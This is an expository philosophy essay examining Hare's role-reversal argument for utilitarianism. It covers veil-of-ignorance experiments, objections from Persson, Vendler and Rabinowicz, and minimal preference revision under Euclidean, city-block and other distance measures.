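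The 2021 follow-up shows in the most detail what the exercise changes. In its scenario, a doctor has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first, a 25-year-old arrived moments later, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Participants judged whether it was acceptable for the doctor to give it to the younger patient. Some had first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient. Someone with that chance would die at 52.5 on average if the older patient got the ventilator, and at 72.5 if the younger one did.

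In the first study, with 414 participants, 66 per cent of those who had done the exercise found it acceptable to favour the younger patient, against 53 per cent of those who had not. In a replication with 1,256 participants, the figures were 61 and 53 per cent. The replication also had enough older participants to compare results by age.

| Age of participant | Found it acceptable, no exercise | Found it acceptable, after the exercise | Wanted it during the exercise |
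|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% | 83% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% | 75% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% | 62% |

Without the exercise, older people were much less willing to favour the young. After it, the three age groups gave almost the same answer, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the exercise eliminated self-serving bias among older participants. That result is based on only 37 people aged 60 or over who did the exercise and passed the comprehension checks. When the researchers also included everyone who had failed a check, 55 per cent of older people approved after the exercise, still well above the 33 per cent who approved without it.

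The right-hand column records a preference about a hypothetical case, and the column beside it records a moral judgement that the same people made minutes later. Among the youngest participants, 83 per cent wanted the ventilator to go to the younger patient when they might have been either patient, but only 62 per cent called this acceptable. The wording may explain part of the difference, since people can want something without finding it morally acceptable. But many young participants evidently acquired or expressed the preference without letting it settle their judgement. Hare's argument requires the preference and the judgement to match, because he took a moral judgement to express the preferences a person has after weighing every position.

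The comparison between groups also leaves it uncertain whether anybody's preferences changed, because the researchers did not ask those who did the exercise for their view beforehand. The exercise may have revised an existing view, or it may have helped people form a view they didn't have. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) lends some support to the second possibility. It shows experimentally that moral judgements can completely reverse when people respond through a different task, such as rating options, and suggests that people sometimes construct these judgements on the spot. On that reading, the veil would be another way of asking the question, and the shift would be the same kind of change as the one between the teacher's two answers at breakfast.

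### The larger total or the worst-off?

In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their findings support consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results and includes utilitarianism. But several of their dilemmas can't distinguish a concern for the total good from a concern for whoever would do worst. Without a ventilator, the 25-year-old would lose more years than the 65-year-old and die much younger, so someone who always helps the person with the worst prospects would also favour the younger patient. In the footbridge dilemma, somebody dies whatever happens, so a rule based only on the worst outcome for any individual favours neither option.

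In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five online studies with 2,508 participants in total. Participants played a tree-harvesting game in groups of four, where some positions were far more productive than others. Before playing, they chose a rule for an AI assistant, which would either help the most disadvantaged players or maximize the harvest by helping players who were already well placed. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose.

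Not knowing their own position made people more likely to choose the rule that favoured the worst-off, even though that rule did not produce the largest total. In the two largest studies, with about 890 participants each, the odds of choosing it were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high among people who did not know their position as among those who did.

Caution about risk could explain this without any change in moral preferences. A selfish player who might end up in the poorest position has reason to choose the rule that helps the disadvantaged. In Weidinger and colleagues' first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for 51.2 per cent. However, participants gave those explanations after choosing, and somebody who has just picked the rule for the disadvantaged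 is likely to call it fair whatever her reason was. In a further study, the researchers told participants that the other players were computer programs, so there was nobody to be fair to, and the veil still made them more likely to choose that rule.

The wording of the rules seems to have mattered as well. When Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B", still showing what each player would harvest, they found no significant effect of the veil. That study had only 235 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the word "disadvantaged" may have caused some of the effect found with the original descriptions.

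The researchers also tested whether people would keep their choices once they knew their positions. After the game, each participant received a new position and chose again. In the second study, some people had chosen the rule for the worst-off, had benefited from it, and would now do better under the other rule. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. A wish to look consistent can't easily explain the gap, because both groups had made the same earlier choice. Among people who had chosen the rule for the largest harvest and would now do worse under it, only 29 per cent of the veil group and 33 per cent of the others kept their choice.

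This is better evidence of a lasting preference than a single answer to a dilemma, although it covers only minutes, and two of the five studies found no significant difference of this kind. The preferences were between rules, and the people who held on to them most firmly had declined to maximise. Anyone who thinks that an impartial standpoint leads to the utilitarian sum has to explain this result.

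*X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments* (Paulo and Pölzler, 2020) describes older experiments in which Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked groups to discuss four principles for distributing income. Most groups chose a compromise that maximised average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and none chose Rawls's principle, which gives priority to the worst-off. Other researchers have replicated the result. Paulo and Pölzler point out that most such studies hid only the participants' incomes, leaving them aware of their race and sex, and often tested the veil together with other features of Rawls's set-up. Group members also talked to one another, which can change what people want independently of the veil.

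Paulo and Pölzler hold that agreement behind a veil of ignorance supports a moral claim only if the veil is effective, meaning that it removes the influence of facts about ourselves that shouldn't matter, and robust, meaning that its results don't depend on other irrelevant details. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (2023) casts doubt on robustness. Bruno and colleagues used dilemmas about self-driving cars to compare a veil modelled on Rawls with one modelled on Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances. The effect on moral reasoning seemed to depend on the order in which participants received the information. Participants also chose the utilitarian option less often when they were personally involved.

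Even a robust preference for saving the greater number may not show that someone cares about everyone equally. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* compared people's willingness to sacrifice one person for several with their views on matters such as giving to charity. People who were more willing to approve of the sacrifice were no more impartial when impartiality might go against their own interests. A participant who approves of pushing one person off a footbridge to save five may be applying a rule about numbers, with little concern for any of the six people.

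### How accurately do people imagine?

Suppose the teacher imagines John's wait and forms a preference of -1, where John's own is -3. The sum becomes 4 - 1 - 2 = +1, so the teacher cycles. Hare would say that the teacher never fully knew what John wanted, so the mistake doesn't refute Conditional Reflection. But the principle doesn't help the teacher much in practice if he can't tell an accurate picture from an inaccurate one, and both may feel equally vivid.

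Schwitzgebel explains why it is hard to work out what you would want in someone else's position. You have to decide which of your desires, beliefs and character traits to replace with theirs, and then predict how the resulting person would react. In extreme cases there may be no right answer. He doubts, for example, that there is a fact about what treat you would want if you were a prize-winning show poodle. It is simpler to find out what such dogs like. Likewise, the teacher could ask the secretary to put John on the phone.

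Imagining being someone else can be hard even when the experimenters spell out every outcome. In the larger ventilator study, 45 per cent of the people who imagined having an even chance of being either patient failed at least one comprehension check, against 13 per cent of those who only judged the case. The first group had to pass two checks instead of one, but 45 per cent is still a high failure rate for such a simple task.

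Participants' own ages also seem to have influenced their choices behind the veil. Everyone who did the exercise faced the same odds and the same lifespans, yet 83 per cent of those under 31 wanted the ventilator to go to the younger patient, compared with 62 per cent of those aged 60 or over. If they had all fully taken on the desires of both a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old, it would be hard to see why their own ages should matter. Young participants may have found it easy to picture what they would lose by dying at 25 but seen death at 65 as a distant event that hardly concerned them, while older participants know from experience that people of 65 have plans.

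Illness allows a more direct comparison, because patients live the life that healthy people have to imagine. Healthy people commonly rate life on dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood of someone whose kidneys have failed, lower than dialysis patients rate their own lives. The same is true of life with a colostomy, an operation that redirects the bowel through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that healthy people rate life on dialysis at 40 out of 100 and patients rate it at 60. Healthy people may have underestimated it by 20 points, but the gap could also arise in other ways.

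If healthy people are making a mistake, a likely cause is projection, in which they attribute their present tastes and feelings to the person they imagine being. A keen swimmer thinks of the swimming she would have to give up and pays less attention to the parts of her day that would stay the same. She may also assume that the five-hundredth session would be as much of a shock as the first. This is the error in the Cherry Pie Problem, because she asks how she would feel as she is now instead of how a patient feels.

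Adaptation changes the patient herself. Over several years on dialysis, she may learn to manage the treatment and plan her week around it. She may lose interest in swimming and take up chess. The swimmer's 40 could then be accurate for her first month on dialysis, and the patient's 60 accurate for her tenth year. Hare would have the swimmer's preference match the 60, because the role-reversed situation includes the patient's current desires. The swimmer might hesitate if she suspected that the patient had merely lowered her hopes. This worry about adaptive preferences led Daskal to revise the argument.

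Another possibility is that patients and healthy people agree about what life on dialysis is like but use the same numbers to mean different things. A patient who answers 60 may mean that she is doing well for someone with kidney failure, while a healthy person compares the same life with her own. Illness can also change what a patient takes 0 and 100 to stand for. She might have put a week in hospital near the bottom of the scale until she went through something much worse. If the groups use the scale differently in these ways, imagining life on dialysis more accurately would not close the gap between their ratings.

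Researchers can separate these explanations to some extent by following the same people over time. Suppose a patient rates her life at 60 while on dialysis, then rates that same period at 40 after a kidney transplant. Ignorance can't explain the lower rating, because she has lived on dialysis. Either she now uses the scale differently, or she is projecting her present health onto the past, or she remembers dialysis as worse than it was. Asking patients at random moments how they feel avoids errors of memory, but it measures mood, and a person can be cheerful and still badly want to be well.

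Researchers can also replace ratings with trade-offs, asking people how many of their next ten years they would give up to spend the rest in full health instead of on dialysis. If a patient would give up two years and a healthy person imagining dialysis would give up five, they disagree about something more definite than what a rating of 60 means. The answers still depend on how each person feels about a shorter life. A patient with young children may refuse to give up even one year, however much she hates the treatment.

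Conditional Reflection requires the imagined preference to be exactly as strong as the real one, so it depends on this kind of measurement. A healthy person who imagines dialysis carefully and answers 60 would appear to match a patient who answers 60. If they use the scale differently, their preferences may differ in strength even though they chose the same number.

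## Do the preferences I take on from others conflict with my own?

Suppose that Conditional Reflection is true and that the teacher has imagined both students' positions perfectly. He still wants the ride with strength 4, but he now also opposes it with strength 3 for the case in which he is John and strength 2 for the case in which he is Mary. Hare thought the rest was easy, because a disagreement between three people had become a conflict within one person, and people settle such conflicts every day by doing what they most want on balance.

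In Hare's example, which Rabinowicz quotes, a motorist can park only if he moves a bicycle. If the bicycle is his own, he weighs the moderate nuisance of moving it against the greater nuisance of having nowhere to park, and he moves it. Hare saw no reason to treat the case differently if the bicycle belongs to someone who would mildly prefer him to leave it alone. By imagining himself in the cyclist's position, the motorist acquires the cyclist's aversion to having the bicycle moved and can weigh it like any other wish of his own.

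### Three preferences about three cases

The motorist who owns the bicycle has two preferences about one event and can't satisfy both. The teacher faces no such conflict. If he cycles, he gets what he wants for the actual morning. His preference of -3 concerns a case in which he is John, and since that case never arises, nothing he does this morning can frustrate it. The same is true of the -2. G. F. Schueler pointed this out in 1984, as did Ingmar Persson in 1989, and Rabinowicz calls it the No-Conflict Problem.

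A woman who wants an umbrella if it rains and free hands if it stays dry has no conflict to resolve. She checks the weather and acts on whichever preference applies.

The ride does frustrate John's and Mary's own preferences. But in Hare's argument, those preferences count only by becoming the teacher's, and the preferences he has acquired are about situations he is not in.

In *Hare and Moral Thinking*, Lebon breaks Hare's argument into eleven steps. In the eighth, universalizability is meant to close the gap by turning what I want for the case in which I am in your position into something I want for the actual case. But universalizability applies to moral judgements, and the teacher's preference about being John is not yet one, so it is unclear why he should have to extend it to the actual morning.

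### Extending one preference at a time

Universalizability requires the teacher to change his preferences, because as long as he favours the ride for one case and opposes it for the other two, he has not reached a moral judgement. As Rabinowicz reads him, Hare proposed a kind of trial and error. The teacher takes one of his preferences, extends it to every case, and checks whether it is strong enough to outweigh any opposing preferences there. If it isn't, he tries another.

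This works when only John is waiting. The teacher extends his +4 preference for the ride to the case in which he is John, where he also has a preference of -3. Both preferences now concern the same case, so they conflict, and the stronger one prevails. He can prescribe the ride for both cases, which agrees with the utilitarian sum of +1. If John's preference had been -5, it would have outweighed the +4 when the teacher extended it to the actual morning, and he would have had to drive, which agrees with the new sum of -1.

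In *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, a doctoral thesis defending Hare's theory, Elstein (2013) concludes from this that Schueler misread Hare. Schueler thought Hare was weighing a preference about the actual case against a preference about a hypothetical one. Hare extends the first preference to the hypothetical case before he compares them, so both concern the same case. But Elstein accepts Persson's objection that the method breaks down when a third person is involved.

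With Mary waiting as well, the teacher extends his +4 to two hypothetical cases.

| Case | Preference he already has | Preference he extends to it | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual morning | +4 | – | +4 |
| He is John | -3 | +4 | +1 |
| He is Mary | -2 | +4 | +2 |

The ride wins in every row, although the sum of the three original preferences is -1. The -3 and the -2 outweigh the +4 only when added together, and they never appear in the same row. The method therefore favours whoever has the strongest single preference. If eight more students as impatient as John joined the queue, the sum would fall to -25, but the teacher could still prescribe the ride, because his +4 would be weighed against each student's preference separately.

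The method can also let one objector defeat a majority. Elstein considers a case in which two people want something equally and a third is slightly more strongly opposed, say with strengths of +4, +4 and -5. The sum is +3, in favour. But when the person deliberating extends a +4 to the objector's case, the -5 outweighs it, and when he extends the -5 to either of the other cases, it outweighs the +4 there. On Rabinowicz's account of the method, the objector wins. Elstein reads the method slightly differently and concludes that the person deliberating could say neither that he ought to act nor that he ought not to. On both readings, the two preferences in favour don't add together, so the method can't yield the utilitarian sum.

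### Pretending not to know which case is actual

The woman with the umbrella would have a conflict if she had to decide before she knew the weather. A single decision would then have to serve for both rain and sunshine, and she would have to weigh the risk of getting wet against the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. Persson proposed to create the same kind of conflict for the teacher. Once he has acquired all three preferences, he should pretend not to know which of the three cases is actual, treat them as equally likely, and choose the option with the best expected value, as in a model that Harsanyi had already developed. For cycling, the calculation is:

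(1/3 × 4) + (1/3 × -3) + (1/3 × -2) = -1/3

The result is negative, so he drives. The expected value is the utilitarian sum divided by the number of people, so the two always lead to the same decision about whether to act. If the teacher's own preference were +6, the expected value would be +1/3 and he would cycle, even though he would still have a two in three chance of being a student who wanted him to drive.

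The arithmetic gives Hare the result he wanted, but the teacher knows that he is the teacher. Persson himself saw the difficulty. Hare held that rational people form their preferences on all the relevant information, but this remedy requires them to ignore some of it. Rabinowicz sums up the objection as "pretence in, pretence out". By supposing that he might be John, the teacher learns what he would have reason to do if he might be John. Once he stops pretending, he no longer has that reason, just as a woman who can see that the sky is clear has no reason to carry an umbrella, even if carrying one would have been the best choice with the curtains drawn.

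Rabinowicz also doubts that someone in the teacher's position could keep up the pretence. Only the teacher has to decide whether to cycle, and he can't seriously make that decision while supposing that he may be the person sitting in the corridor.

A defender of the remedy might reply that the ignorance is only a device for working out what follows from giving each position equal weight. The teacher need not believe he might be John, just as someone can cut a cake as though she might get the smallest slice without believing that she will. That is fair, but the teacher then needs some other reason to weight the positions equally. Universalizability does not give him one, because it requires the same verdict for all three cases, and he could also reach that by giving his own position most of the weight and keeping the result whichever role he imagined.

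### Living through every role

Hare did not adopt Persson's remedy, because he wanted moral thinking to rely on full information. In 1989 he offered an alternative, which Rabinowicz (2010) describes in *Odwracanie ról* ("Role Reversals"). I place all the role-reversed situations in one world, where I occupy each role in turn. If the roles are too different for one person to live through, I can treat them as successive dreams or hallucinations that feel as real as waking life. The teacher would enjoy his ride, then dream of waiting as John, then as Mary.

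The paper replies to the philosopher Krzysztof Saja, who defends a similar idea. Saja holds that the teacher should treat each of the three cases as certain to happen, instead of giving each a probability of one third. The teacher would then not be ignorant of anything, and the preferences would add up to -1.

Elstein calls Hare's solution "tentative and unimpressive", and Rabinowicz finds it rather desperate. If I dream that I am a prisoner, I may long in the dream to be released. When I think about the dream while awake, I need not want that release nearly as much, because it is only a dream. Conditional Reflection seems to fail for dreams, and without it the teacher does not acquire the preferences of -3 and -2. Hare would answer that only experiences matter and that a dream can be as intense as waking life. Rabinowicz replies that this is a personal view which many people reject, so it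 can't support an argument meant for everyone. It also fits badly with Hare's claim to count preferences of every kind, since a dying man's preference about where he is buried is not a preference for an experience.

Saja's proposal also involves pretending. Rabinowicz asks why it should be acceptable to pretend to know something false if it is unacceptable to pretend not to know something true. The teacher will not become John, so a conclusion reached by supposing that he will is no more binding than one reached by supposing that he might.

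Moreover, occupying every role would not by itself create a conflict. The teacher could want to cycle when he was the teacher and want the teacher to drive when he was John, and he could get his way on both turns. Only universalizability prevents this, by requiring the same answer on every turn. But it already required the same answer when the other cases were hypothetical, so making them real adds nothing.

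Saja suggests that we could instead imagine a possible world in which people exchange roles, without supposing it is the actual one. Rabinowicz doubts that a verdict about such a world would carry over to ours, because the exchange might itself matter morally. If everyone in a group takes a turn at being the one who can make a sacrifice for the rest, it may be fair to require it of each of them, since the others will make it too. It is harder to justify requiring it of someone when nobody else will ever be in that position. A teacher who took turns with his students would get back the comfort he gave up, whereas the actual teacher would lose his ride and get nothing in return.

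### One morning, three perspectives

All these remedies assume that the teacher is thinking about three different cases. Zeno Vendler denied this. Hare had written that the actual and the role-reversed situations differ only in which individuals occupy the roles. Vendler replied that the two situations contain the same individuals in the same roles, and differ only in which individual is "I".

Vendler took his argument from David Hume, who observed that he never found a separate experience of himself among his experiences. Vendler concluded that "I" has no content of its own. When the teacher imagines being John, he imagines John's impatience, John's memories and the view from John's chair. Once he has done this completely, what he imagines contains nothing of himself. He has represented John's experiences, which are already part of the actual morning. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes,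 Vendler writes that in imagining being someone else "I merely switch perspectives" on the world.

If Vendler is right, the No-Conflict Problem disappears. The teacher's -3 is about the same ride as his +4, and he can't satisfy both. He can balance all three preferences as he would any three wishes about how to spend the morning, and he arrives at -1 without pretending anything.

Elstein objects that this makes the argument prove too much. The argument no longer uses universalizability, and Vendler himself said he could make no sense of Hare's use of it. But if the argument doesn't need universalizability, anyone who merely understands what other people want is committed to utilitarianism, even someone who never makes a moral judgement, which Elstein finds absurd. Vendler avoids this result by assuming that morality requires us to be indifferent between one person's point of view and another's.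 That assumption is a substantive principle of impartiality, which Hare had hoped to do without.

The principle is also not enough for utilitarianism. Elstein points out that someone can be impartial between people without settling conflicts between them the way one person settles conflicts among his own wishes. A rule that always helps whoever is worst off, like the one in Weidinger's tree-harvesting game, is also impartial.

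### Who is the "I" that I care about?

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg found a more serious difficulty with Vendler's solution. The teacher can balance the three preferences only if he has all three, and he acquires two of them through Conditional Reflection. In their view, that principle expresses self-concern, the care that any well-integrated person has for himself, including in situations that may never arise.

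In his reply to Saja, Rabinowicz illustrates this with a broken leg. If he broke his leg, he would want medical help, so he already wants help for that situation, and he may carry a mobile phone in case it happens. He can also see why self-concern might extend to situations he is convinced will never occur, since he could be wrong and evolution would have favoured being prepared. But in all these situations, he is concerned about the same person. He could have had a different job, wife or character and still been Włodek Rabinowicz, and his self-concern covers all those possibilities. He doesn't think it extends to cases in which "I" stands for somebody else.

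On Vendler's account, that is what happens when the teacher imagines being John. The "I" in the thought experiment is an empty frame that any set of experiences can fill, and here John's experiences fill it. The teacher can represent John's dislike of the ride in every detail, but the teacher's concern for himself gives him no reason to share that dislike. If Conditional Reflection doesn't apply, each of the three preferences stays in a separate perspective, and nobody has them all.

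Hare therefore faces a dilemma. If the teacher, in imagining being John, only sees the actual morning from John's perspective, John's preference conflicts with the teacher's, but self-concern does not require the teacher to adopt it. If the teacher instead imagines a different case, in which he himself is waiting in the corridor, self-concern requires him to adopt the preference he would have there, but that preference does not conflict with his wish to cycle this morning.

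In *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, Coetzee (1992) reaches a related conclusion. Coetzee argues that Hare cannot coherently say who the person in the role-reversed situation is supposed to be, and that the wants the decision-maker is told to treat as his own are not properly his. If so, Hare cannot explain why knowing about those wants should move the decision-maker to act.

Saja tries to escape the dilemma by extending self-concern. He infers from Hare's prescriptive "I" that wherever there is an "I", there is self-concern, even when the "I" is John. Rabinowicz accepts this as an account of Hare's view but thinks it is too easy to be true. "I" normally refers to the person I am, so I naturally associate the word with concern, but this is a psychological habit that people can resist. Someone might say, "I'm going to rob Jones. If I were Jones, I would take it very badly.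 But it doesn't bother me, because I don't care about Jones." The thief is callous, but he doesn't contradict himself. He has empathy without sympathy, since he can put himself in Jones's place and remain indifferent to him.

Saja answers that the thief only knows what Jones wants, and has not imagined wanting it himself. Rabinowicz doubts that anyone can empathise in this detached way. On current theories of empathy as simulation, we understand another person by running our own decision-making system "off-line", as a model of theirs. If the thief predicts Jones's distress this way, he has already put himself in Jones's place. Rabinowicz concludes that he isn't sure which of them is right.

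The theory of simulation does not settle the matter, because Saja could say that a simulation without concern leaves out something that Hare's thought experiment requires. But then the thief could ask why he should perform that thought experiment when he can already learn all he wants to know about Jones from a simulation. Batson's finding that people who imagine another person's feelings tend to feel for them doesn't help Saja much either. We would expect such a tendency if the link between imagining and caring were psychological, but Saja needs the link to hold without exception.

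Elstein offers another solution, which uses centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a location in it that serves as a point of view. The actual morning as the teacher sees it and as John sees it are one possible world with two centres. Vendler could then be right that the teacher imagines no new possible world, and Hare could still be right that the teacher considers different cases. Elstein holds that prudence is concerned with centred worlds, so Conditional Reflection can apply to them as well.

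This allows the teacher to form a preference about the morning as centred on John, but it doesn't show that he has to. Prudence normally deals with different points of view within one life, such as the teacher's at nine o'clock and at noon. Rabinowicz doubted whether self-concern crosses from one person to another, and describing the crossing as a change of centre doesn't remove that doubt.

Treating the cases as different also brings back the No-Conflict Problem, but this is the less damaging side of the dilemma. If self-concern doesn't extend to John, the teacher never acquires the -3 preference. If it does, he has all three preferences and lacks only a justified way to reach one verdict from them. Rabinowicz and Strömberg propose that he revise the preferences as little as possible until they agree. Elstein proposes that he extend them all to every case at once.

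## Does revising preferences as little as possible lead to the utilitarian answer?

Rabinowicz and Strömberg proposed in 1996 that the teacher should make his three preferences agree, as a moral judgement requires, while changing them as little as possible. He starts with (+4, -3, -2) and must reach a profile of the form (x, x, x), in which he favours or opposes the ride equally strongly whichever role he imagines.

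He may have to give up all three preferences, including his wish to cycle. But it no longer matters that the preferences concern different cases, because he only has to find the nearest profile in which they are all the same.

The principle of minimal change comes from the theory of belief revision. Peter Gärdenfors, whom Rabinowicz quotes, held that a person should change her beliefs no more than new information requires. If Ann learns that her train leaves from platform 4, she should drop her belief that it leaves from platform 2 and keep her belief that it goes to Leeds.

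### The smallest change

To find the smallest change, the teacher needs a way of measuring change. Rabinowicz and Strömberg treat a profile as a point in space, with one dimension for each case, and use ordinary straight-line distance, which mathematicians call Euclidean. To calculate it, take the difference between the old and the new preference for each case, square the differences, add them and take the square root. The root makes no difference to which x comes out best, so the teacher can simply make the sum of squares as small as possible:

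(4 - x)² + (-3 - x)² + (-2 - x)² = 3x² + 2x + 29 = 3(x + 1/3)² + 28⅔

A square is never negative, so the total is smallest when x + 1/3 is zero. The revised profile is (-1/3, -1/3, -1/3), and the teacher ought to drive.

The value -1/3 is the mean of the original preferences. Minimizing the sum of squared differences always gives the mean, because the sum is smallest when the differences above x balance those below it, and this happens only at the mean. Here the wish to cycle is 4⅓ above -1/3, and the other two preferences are 2⅔ and 1⅔ below it, which also total 4⅓.

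The teacher gets the same figure as in Persson's calculation, without pretending not to know who he is. This figure, the mean, always has the same sign as the utilitarian sum, so the smallest revision by this measure agrees with preference utilitarianism for every profile.

To extend the method to several options, Rabinowicz arranges the preferences in a grid, with a row for each option and a column for each case. Suppose the teacher could also take the bus, which is faster than the bicycle but slower than the car. The preference strengths below are invented, but the gaps between cycling and driving are still 4, 3 and 2.

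| Option | The actual morning | He is John | He is Mary | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1⅓ |
| Take the bus | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Drive | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1⅔ |

All the numbers in each row have to become equal, and the sum of squared differences is smallest when they equal the row's original mean. The bus has the highest mean, so the teacher ought to take it, as a preference utilitarian would also conclude. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary here, because adding 10 to every number in John's column would raise all three means equally and leave the verdict unchanged.

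In this proposal, universalizability requires the revised preferences to be uniform, and Rabinowicz and Strömberg also take it to require a measure of distance that treats all the cases alike. The second requirement can change the result. If the teacher counted changes to his preference about the actual morning twice, the best x would be (4 + 4 - 3 - 2)/4 = +3/4, and he would prescribe the ride for all three cases. Rabinowicz thinks that such partiality would go against the spirit of universalizability. That is plausible, but the partial teacher still meets Hare's requirement as stated, because it restricts what he may conclude, and his conclusion is the same whichever role he occupies.

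### Other measures, other verdicts

The teacher could also add up the differences without squaring them. This is city-block distance, the length of a walk between two points in a town whose streets form a grid. The total is smallest at the median, the middle preference when they are in order, which is -2 here. Moving x up or down from -2 brings it closer to one of the original preferences but further from the other two, so the total grows.

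Or he could make the largest single change as small as possible. The best x is then halfway between the highest and lowest preferences, at +0.5, where the +4 and the -3 each change by 3.5. Any other value would change one of them by more. Since +0.5 is positive, he ought to cycle.

The table also includes a second profile that Rabinowicz uses, in which one person is indifferent.

| What the teacher minimises | Result for (+4, -3, -2) | Result for (+6, 0, -3) |
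|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | -1/3 (drive) | +1 (cycle) |
| Sum of plain changes | -2 (drive) | 0 (neither) |
| Largest single change | +0.5 (cycle) | +1.5 (cycle) |

In the second profile, the median would stay at 0 even if the +6 were +600. City-block distance in effect turns the decision into a vote. With an odd number of people, the median is negative whenever more than half of them oppose the ride, however mildly, so it can go against the utilitarian sum. With two people, the measure may not pick a single answer. Starting from (+3, -2), for example, every x between -2 and +3 requires a total change of 5.

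When the teacher minimises the largest change, only the two most extreme preferences matter. If eight more students as impatient as John joined the queue, the midpoint would still be +0.5, and the teacher would cycle while ten people waited.

Rabinowicz points out that these measures belong to one family. Each is found by raising every difference to a fixed power, adding the results and taking the corresponding root. The first power gives city-block distance and the second gives Euclidean distance. As the power rises, the largest difference counts for more, until it alone decides the result. In the teacher's case, using cubes instead of squares is enough to change the verdict. The best x is then about +0.17, and he ought to cycle.

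Voting theorists face a similar difficulty when they describe a voting rule as a search for the nearest consensus, meaning the smallest change to the ballots that would make everyone agree on a winner. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If we count the voters who would have to change their ballots, A is closest to a consensus, because only two would have to change. If we count swaps between neighbouring candidates, B is closest. Putting B first on every ballot takes three swaps, one for each of the three voters, whereas putting A first takes four, two for each of the other two voters. The first measure gives plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first places wins, and the second gives the Borda count, which awards points according to each candidate's place in the ranking.

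Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016), in *Distance rationalization of social rules*, note that almost every known voting rule fits this description under some measure of distance. According to *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023), a measure that compares the outcomes of elections instead of the ballots makes almost any rule fit, which somewhat trivialises the idea. Likewise, the teacher can't defend the utilitarian verdict just by showing that it is the smallest change on some measure, because he also needs an independent reason to use that measure.

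### Why square the differences?

Rabinowicz thinks a reasonable measure should treat the cases alike and increase whenever any one preference changes more. Plain differences, squares and cubes all meet both conditions, so the conditions give the teacher no reason to choose squares.

Squaring the differences also raises a puzzle, which the philosopher Christian List put to Rabinowicz. A change of 4 then counts sixteen times as much as a change of 1, so the teacher will accept several small changes to avoid one large one. Because each preference corresponds to a person, this looks like fairness, a wish not to depart much further from one person's preferences than from another's. But a preference utilitarian wants the largest possible total satisfaction and doesn't mind, in itself, if one person bears all the frustration. It is therefore odd that squares lead to the utilitarian answer when plain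 differences, which involve no such concern for fairness, do not. Rabinowicz admits that he doesn't know why, and Elstein is not sure that "fairness" is the right word.

That doubt is reasonable, because x measures the strength of the teacher's new preference, not how satisfied anybody will be. If he drives, he loses his ride completely, whether x is -1/3 or -2. Keeping the changes similar in size therefore doesn't share out the frustration.

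Squaring mainly gives stronger preferences more influence. With plain differences, every preference pulls x towards itself equally hard, however far away it is, so the result resembles a vote. Squaring makes the pull grow in proportion to the distance, so a preference of +6 raises the result more than one of +4. This may explain why squares lead to the utilitarian sum, but it doesn't help justify them, because a teacher who didn't already think that preferences should count in proportion to their strength would have no reason to choose squares over plain differences.

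Elstein argues for averaging from how people settle conflicts among their own wishes. Someone who badly wants to see a film will go despite the price and the rain if she minds both only slightly. She gives the strong wish more weight, as averaging does, whereas the median of her three preferences would keep her at home. If the teacher treats the preferences he has taken on from his students as he treats his own, he should average those too. But the filmgoer's wishes all concern the same evening, while the teacher's preferences still concern three different cases. The argument therefore leaves the original problem open, which was whether he should treat them like ordinary conflicting wishes.

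There is also a mathematical argument for Euclidean distance. In *What's so special about Euclidean distance?*, D'Agostino and Dardanoni (2009) prove that two general properties, together with some natural conditions, single out several versions of Euclidean distance from a wide class of measures. They apply the result to measuring mobility and to spatial theories of voting, and offer it as a test of whether Euclidean distance suits other subjects. To use their test here, someone would have to show that a measure of preference change should have those properties, without relying on the fact that the utilitarian answer follows.

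### Why change as little as possible?

Even if everyone agreed on a measure, the teacher might ask why he should keep the change small. There is good reason to keep changes in belief small, because giving up a belief means giving up something one takes to be true, and adding beliefs without evidence is irresponsible. Rabinowicz sees no parallel reason for preferences unless preferences are themselves beliefs about what is valuable, a view he considers highly questionable. Hare could hardly adopt that view either, since he distinguished prescriptions sharply from statements of fact.

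Rabinowicz suggests mental economy as another possible justification. Preferences are hard to change, and large changes may be harder than small ones. But if the aim is to save effort, the measure of distance should reflect how hard each preference is to change, and some are harder than others. The teacher may have loved cycling for ten years, but he acquired his preference about being John five minutes ago. It would be easiest for him to keep the first and drop the second, but Rabinowicz and Strömberg rule out that kind of partiality.

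In *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner formally model what minimal change in preferences might involve. In their model, someone adjusts her preferences to accommodate input from an authoritative source, keeping them consistent and giving up no more information than necessary. Haret and Wallner assume that she should preserve as much as she can, so their model doesn't answer the teacher's question.

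The proposal also relies on Hare's view that accepting a prescription is the same as having a preference. Universalizability requires the teacher's moral prescriptions to be uniform, and it applies to his preferences only if the two are the same. If they are different, he can prescribe the car for all three cases and still want the ride, as people often do when they act from duty. His preferences could stay at (+4, -3, -2), and there would be no revision to measure. A defender could instead look for the universal prescription that best agrees with his existing preferences, but she would need a measure of agreement and would again have to choose between means, medians and midpoints.

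### Extending every preference at once

Minimal revision also abandons Hare's idea that a conflict between people becomes a conflict within one person. Elstein found a way to keep this idea by having the teacher extend all three preferences before comparing them. Hare had the teacher extend one preference at a time, so John's and Mary's preferences never combined against the wish to cycle.

| Case | His preference before | His preferences after extending all three | Balance |
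|---|---|---|---|
| The actual morning | +4 | +4, -3, -2 | -1 |
| He is John | -3 | +4, -3, -2 | -1 |
| He is Mary | -2 | +4, -3, -2 | -1 |

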